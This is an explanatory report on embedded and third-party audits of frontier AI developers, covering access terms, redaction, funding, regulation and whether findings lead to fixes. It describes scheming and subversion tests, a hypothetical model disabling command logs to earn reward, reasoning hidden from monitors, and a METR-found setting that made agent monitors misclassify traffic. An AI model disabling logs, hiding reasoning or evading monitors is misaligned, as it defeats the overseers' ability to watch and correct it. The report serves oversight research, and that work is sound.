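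Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. So evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they can share.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove sensitive details. After Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the November assessment of its research speed, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

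If a METR report marks where evidence was left out, readers learn what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. This is still much better than leaving the gaps unmarked, because readers know which conclusions they have to trust METR on.

Anthropic's other main arrangement is a commercial one with the consulting firm Accenture, which it chose in September to test its models, assess their alignment and try to get past their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators watch models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation.

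But Anthropic funds the evaluations directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither source existed yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has more than one commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

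Anthropic also works with SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

### Four organisations at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task.

Apollo Research has the broadest one. Its question is whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI asked them to assess four claims, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In plainer words, they are:

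1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect this.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. It also promised conversations with researchers who could explain this material.

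Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has the narrower task of examining whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from training and testing, selected alignment tests and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

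METR's role was less settled when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI said it intended METR to look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR would be able to query checkpoints from the run, read transcripts and monitoring records, and choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two had also tentatively agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors.

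Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an audit of OpenAI's claims.

### What the evaluators may publish

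The table compares the four arrangements whose terms are clearest. It omits Goodfire's work and METR's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Employee-like access | Access comparable to an employee's | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints | A handful, at least one of them internal-only |
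| Records | Internal tools and systems | Training and decisions about models | Selected training data, test results and monitoring records | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Company staff | Employee-like access | Direct conversations | Pre-approved staff; others only with OpenAI's involvement | None listed |
| Length | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Investment planned over five years | Four months | Six weeks |
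| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive details but not veto conclusions | No reporting standard yet | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Payment | No fee, by METR's usual policy | Anthropic funds the work | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |

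Both OpenAI pilots improve on the 2025 contracts by letting the evaluators describe their own working conditions. OpenAI can still refuse requests for access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a finding, but it can't ask Apollo to remove the finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

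Information from staff is harder to publish. Apollo can use what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer at Tarn tells an auditor that one release skipped its safety review. Under similar terms, the auditor could ask Tarn to confirm this or check Tarn's records for the review. If Tarn declined and the auditor couldn't access the records, the auditor could report only that Tarn had declined and that this limited the conclusions. The rule protects a company from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company considerable control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

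Transluce accepted a stricter limit on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and can't publish any results about them. If it found a serious fault in a model like the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. An unredacted version of the report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management would know about the fault. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

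### Does this meet Altman's promise?

Critics say the pilots fall well short of employee-like access, and the published terms support that criticism. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. When an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

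Restricting which employees an auditor can interview matters because employees may know about problems the auditor would not think to look for. If Tarn approved only the people who wrote its safety report, the auditor would mostly hear the report's arguments again. An engineer who had seen the monitors fail might be willing to talk to the auditor privately but not through the company.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. This is compatible with the criticism, since the evaluators can see things outsiders normally can't and still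 have much less freedom than an employee.

Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord, but notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. He hopes the pilot will lead OpenAI to keep that promise, but suspects the company is retreating from it.

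Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing publicly about how much access the agreement gave. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued.

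If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could not do the job OpenAI announced. Evidence from one part of one model's training might support the first of the four claims for that part, but it would not show whether models had attempted subversion while staff were using them. To check that, Apollo would need records of internal use. Nightingale also concluded that the access was insufficient to assess the claims and was less than OpenAI had announced.

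Chen's reply leaves open the possibility that access will grow, and the word "selected" in OpenAI's announcement gave the company some discretion. But the announcement promised more than one model and checkpoint for the first stage alone, so Apollo had good reason to expect more than one part of one model's training. Apollo had also said before the dispute that the pilot did not meet Apollo's standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo accepted the terms as a first step, and the two companies now disagree over whether OpenAI is meeting even those terms.

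### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Most of the detailed public terms for auditor access concern Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in the early 2026 assessment of rogue deployments, which METR designed to repeat periodically instead of waiting for each new release. METR got deep access, but only for that limited project. xAI was not among the four participants. It has since signed the Accord, as have Google and Meta, but the Accord alone does not give any particular auditor a right of access.

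Many leading Chinese developers offer almost the opposite combination. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their main models, so anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune a model, read its activations and compute gradients without asking permission. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated three DeepSeek models by running the published weights on its own servers, so DeepSeek could not filter the answers or send the questions to another model.

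With published weights, an auditor could test a model's capabilities more thoroughly than most auditors of closed models can. But the weights do not come with training data, internal logs or interviews, so the auditor would know almost nothing about how the developer supervised its unreleased models.

### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to disclose information, which they can do without letting an outsider examine a model. Far fewer laws require companies to allow outside examination.

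| | What the developer discloses | Who must get access | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation and information the Commission requests | The Commission, or experts it appoints, when it orders an evaluation | Commission's powers apply since August 2, 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework and model reports, sent to the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
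| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, release reports and serious incidents | Nobody | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Nobody | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The European Union has the strongest power to demand access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the law. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

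If Tarn sold Heron in Europe, the Commission could therefore ask for much more than an API key. But only the Commission can decide to use this power. An independent auditor it had not appointed could not use Article 92 to get into Tarn's offices.

The Code of Practice gives outside evaluators a more regular role. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

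After release, signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chains of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. With this access, an auditor of Heron could distinguish the model's refusals from Tarn's filters, which an ordinary API account does not allow, but would not get Tarn's internal messages or training records. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

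California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess them. OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, and it can comply by reporting that none were. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not give auditors access to check those statements.

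California's SB 53 may help auditors indirectly. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. Both provisions could reveal information that an API test would miss, though the summaries rely on the company's own assessment and the protections help only if an employee decides to report something.

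New York's RAISE Act will require developers to make similar disclosures and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), proposed in July 2026, is not yet law. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and has offered third-party assessments instead. For American developers, the dispute with Apollo is therefore also a test of whether voluntary access can substitute for oversight by a regulator.

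## What does a credible audit need besides access?

Anthropic's researchers have more access to its models than any outsider is likely to get, yet their tests can still miss the problems they are designed to detect. Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model, was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but the company's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it (Charnock, Williams et al., *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

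Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared twelve days after Altman pledged employee-like access, and its title sums up the difficulty. An auditor with a desk at Tarn and every password could still choose a bad test, run out of time, depend on Tarn for next year's income or lose the right to publish.

### The right test and enough time

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. Suppose an auditor checks Tarn's claim about attack code by giving Heron 200 puzzles from a student hacking contest, and Heron fails most of them. Contest puzzles often require finding a trick that the author has hidden, whereas real attacks can take patient work on large programs. Heron might therefore fail the puzzles and still be able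 to attack real software successfully. Reading Heron's activations during the test would not fix this mismatch between the puzzles and the claim.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to explain why their measure captures what they say it does and how closely the test resembles real use. OpenAI also wants evaluation reports to specify which claim a test was meant to support.

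Auditors also need enough time. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend only two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI agreed to add a later visit, and the wider set of transcripts the auditors got then led them to revise their report.

### Levels of assurance and levels of access

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor had to rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

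| Level | What the audit can claim | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | How well the company as a whole manages risk, with more non-public evidence and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
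| AAL-3 | The same, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, Tarn's auditor could report that Heron failed the hacking tasks. At AAL-2, the auditor could also report on whether Tarn's monitoring and security made an accident inside the company unlikely. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that the finding lapses automatically when, for example, Tarn gives Heron a new tool.

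In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) examine what auditors receive rather than how much confidence their conclusions deserve. They argue that outside evaluators often have too little access to the model, too little information about it and too little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so they propose defined access levels that companies, evaluators and regulators could all use. A single label such as "white-box" can hide a lack of information or time. An auditor who had Heron's weights for three days, with no notes on how to prompt it, might learn less than one who had an API account, Tarn's own prompting guide and three months.

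### Broad reviews and specific claims

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, sets out how outside evaluators could work inside a developer. At a minimum, the evaluators would examine whether monitors cover the important actions of the company's AI agents, what those agents can access, and whether models stay aligned from training through to use. Charnock and colleagues think this work should be continuous because companies' systems change so quickly. American regulators already keep an ongoing presence at nuclear power plants, with at least two resident inspectors at each. Evaluators would get any relevant information they asked for unless the company gave a specific reason to refuse.

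The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, lists five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company, come from several organisations with different viewpoints, be open about their methods and terms, be protected from retaliation, and have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a narrower method, in which the evaluator tries to verify or refute specific safety claims. This gives an audit a clear result, but an auditor who checks only those claims may overlook other problems. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to find "unknown unknowns". Brundage and colleagues would include information security and social harms, such as addiction to AI, in audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's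 *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

An auditor could combine these approaches by checking Tarn's claims first and keeping some time for anything odd that turned up. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point.

The proposals also come from a small group. Stephen Casper of Harvard helped write three of the papers and signed the letter. Brundage's co-authors and the letter's signatories both included staff of METR and Transluce, which would do much of the evaluation. Evaluators benefit when companies need more evaluation, which is a reason to examine their arguments carefully but not to dismiss them.

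### Working through one claim

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make, including that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers. OpenAI adopted nearly the same four claims for Apollo's pilot about six weeks later, so Apollo largely set the questions for its own audit.

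Suppose Tarn makes this claim about Heron. The auditor and Tarn first agree that the claim covers all of Heron's reinforcement learning, and that subversion includes switching off a monitor or tampering with a log. The auditor then asks for evidence. Apollo Research proposes that people assessing a training run examine checkpoints, transcripts of the model's attempts, the tasks it trained on, the rewards it received, the fine-tuning data and how the developer responded to warning signs.

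In one training task, Heron has to repair a program on a computer that logs Heron's commands. The records show that Heron switched off the logging in 40 of 200 attempts. Those 40 attempts earned an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the others. This would be strong evidence against Tarn's claim, because reinforcement learning tends to strengthen whatever a model did in its high-scoring attempts, even if the scoring software did not use the logs.

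Finding nothing would be harder to interpret. If Heron trained on 5,000 tasks and ten of them rewarded subversion, a random sample of 300 tasks would miss all ten about 54% of the time. The auditor should therefore also search all the transcripts for signs such as disabled monitors, and test several checkpoints, because testing only the finished model could miss an increase in subversive behaviour during training. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo's finding that signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view because the model has learned to keep them out of its written reasoning.

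Tarn's assurance that it had already checked the tasks would not be enough. Anthropic reviews its training tasks for ones that might encourage a model to seek power, but Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not measured how well these reviews work and that some problematic tasks got through.

| What happens in the audit | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|
| One task consistently rewarded switching off the logs | The claim is false |
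| The sample and the searches find nothing | The evidence supports the claim, with an estimate of what the auditor could have missed |
| Tarn provides records from only the last month of training | The evidence supports the claim for that month, and the earlier training is unassessed |
| Tarn removes the key transcripts from the published report | The auditor's conclusion, with a warning that readers can't check it |
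| An engineer describes a rewarded case, but Tarn won't confirm it and the auditor can't prove it | Tarn declined to confirm relevant information, which limits the conclusion |

The last two rows follow the terms of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's promise to list any questions it could not assess, which prevents a company from presenting an unassessed claim as one that passed an audit.

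### Who pays, and who chooses?

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows companies to pay evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. It rules out evaluators that a frontier AI company owns or that do other significant business with one. Accenture would probably fail this test as an evaluator of Anthropic because it is the largest user of Claude Code. Apollo Research asks for market-rate pay, refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and does not let staff work on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

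These rules don't remove the incentive to be lenient. Tarn could pay its auditor in full for a damning report and then hire somebody else the next year. Refusing payment, as METR does, solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator also needs the company's permission to continue. A commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defended evaluators against the charge of being too close to the companies, but took more seriously the report that people at evaluation organisations worry about losing API access if they speak out.

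AI developers usually choose their own auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", so each developer also decides whether to have one. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have their compliance independently audited every year, but they still hire the auditor.

An evaluator that hopes to be bought by the company it assesses also has a reason to please that company. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, and that refusal is a good sign.

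Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that supervises American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Neither measure would determine who pays the auditors. Brundage and colleagues say the field urgently needs to explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

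Apollo knew some of OpenAI's methods before its pilot because the two had already done several joint studies, but such familiarity can also make evaluators less critical. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having colleagues who do not work inside the company review their findings. They also suggest a waiting period before evaluators can take a job with the developer or a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

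### Who may redact the findings?

The letter's signatories would give companies a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI had a broader right to redact the Hugging Face report. Charnock and colleagues note that it covered everything except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

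A company can hide a lot even with a narrow right to redact, because "intellectual property" covers much of what an auditor sees. Anthropic could probably have cited intellectual property to justify most of its redactions from METR's study of Anthropic's research speed. The letter therefore also asks that evaluators be able to speak directly to a company's board, whose members could compare the published conclusions with the full evidence.

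Charnock and colleagues also discuss exit clauses, which let a company block the findings. These might persuade more companies to take part, but they would distort the public record. Suppose auditors examine five developers and find serious problems at two, which then use their exit clauses. Readers would see only three favourable reports. Publishing the purpose and dates of all five audits would at least reveal that two reports were missing. For regular assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months that the developer cannot block.

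Developers have legal reasons to be cautious about audits. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. A developer that agrees to an audit may create similar documents, which a competitor can avoid by refusing one. Charnock and colleagues think companies mostly have to accept this risk, because an audit that could never expose wrongdoing would provide little assurance.

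### Can staff speak freely?

Employees may censor themselves when an evaluator is present, or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator can't see. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff".

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned communications with METR. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

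The three disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, but that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employee with a good reason to talk to an evaluator can still reveal something that a legitimate rule protects, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively against critics. Either way, the episode gives other employees a reason to be careful about what they tell outside assessors, who can't easily find out which conversations didn't happen as a result.

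Tarn could reduce this uncertainty by stating in writing what employees may tell the auditor and by letting someone outside its management judge alleged breaches. Auditors also need protection, and Charnock and colleagues want contracts to preserve evaluators' right to report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer.

### A few insiders or many outsiders?

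In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Thousands of outsiders with API accounts could not have found it, because they had no access to the monitoring system.

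For faults that are visible from outside, numbers can matter more than depth. Suppose an embedded team has a 60% chance of noticing a particular fault in Heron's public answers, while each of 50 outside researchers has only a 5% chance. If the researchers work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 = 92%

The advantage shrinks if they all try similar prompts, but outsiders can bring very different knowledge. For example, a small technical team inside the company might never think to ask Heron in Spanish about voting rules.

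Outsiders need some protection to test models. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that AI companies can restrict researchers' accounts, and that many block requests or limit their models in ways that keep researchers from finding safety problems. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would protect people who test models in good faith and follow established practices.

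The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want companies to embed evaluators and give independent researchers broader access. If Tarn could do only one, the choice should depend on the claim being audited. An embedded evaluator is much better placed to check Tarn's internal monitoring, while a large group of outsiders would probably be better at finding out how Heron treats different kinds of customers.

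### Do companies act on what auditors find?

An accurate audit may still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met stricter criteria for significant risk.

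The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of those 179 findings (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures count only public responses that explicitly credit the finding, so a company that quietly fixed a fault would appear to have done nothing. Companies may therefore have ignored fewer than 86% of the serious findings. If they had silently fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on about 57% of the serious findings. But the public can't tell how many silent fixes there were, and outsiders can't check a fix that nobody announces.

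A company can respond quickly to an auditor's findings. While working on Anthropic's monitoring, METR discovered a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. This was a fairly easy case, because the fix presumably took little work and Anthropic wanted it. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused.

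They propose making a senior employee responsible for responding to findings. Evaluators could take serious or unresolved problems to the board and, if that failed, to a government body. The company would publish which recommendations it accepted, when it would carry them out, and why it rejected the others. If Tarn's auditor found that some of Heron's agents were unmonitored, outsiders could see whether Tarn had promised a fix, and the auditor could return to test it.

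Making audits compulsory would not guarantee results either. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour.
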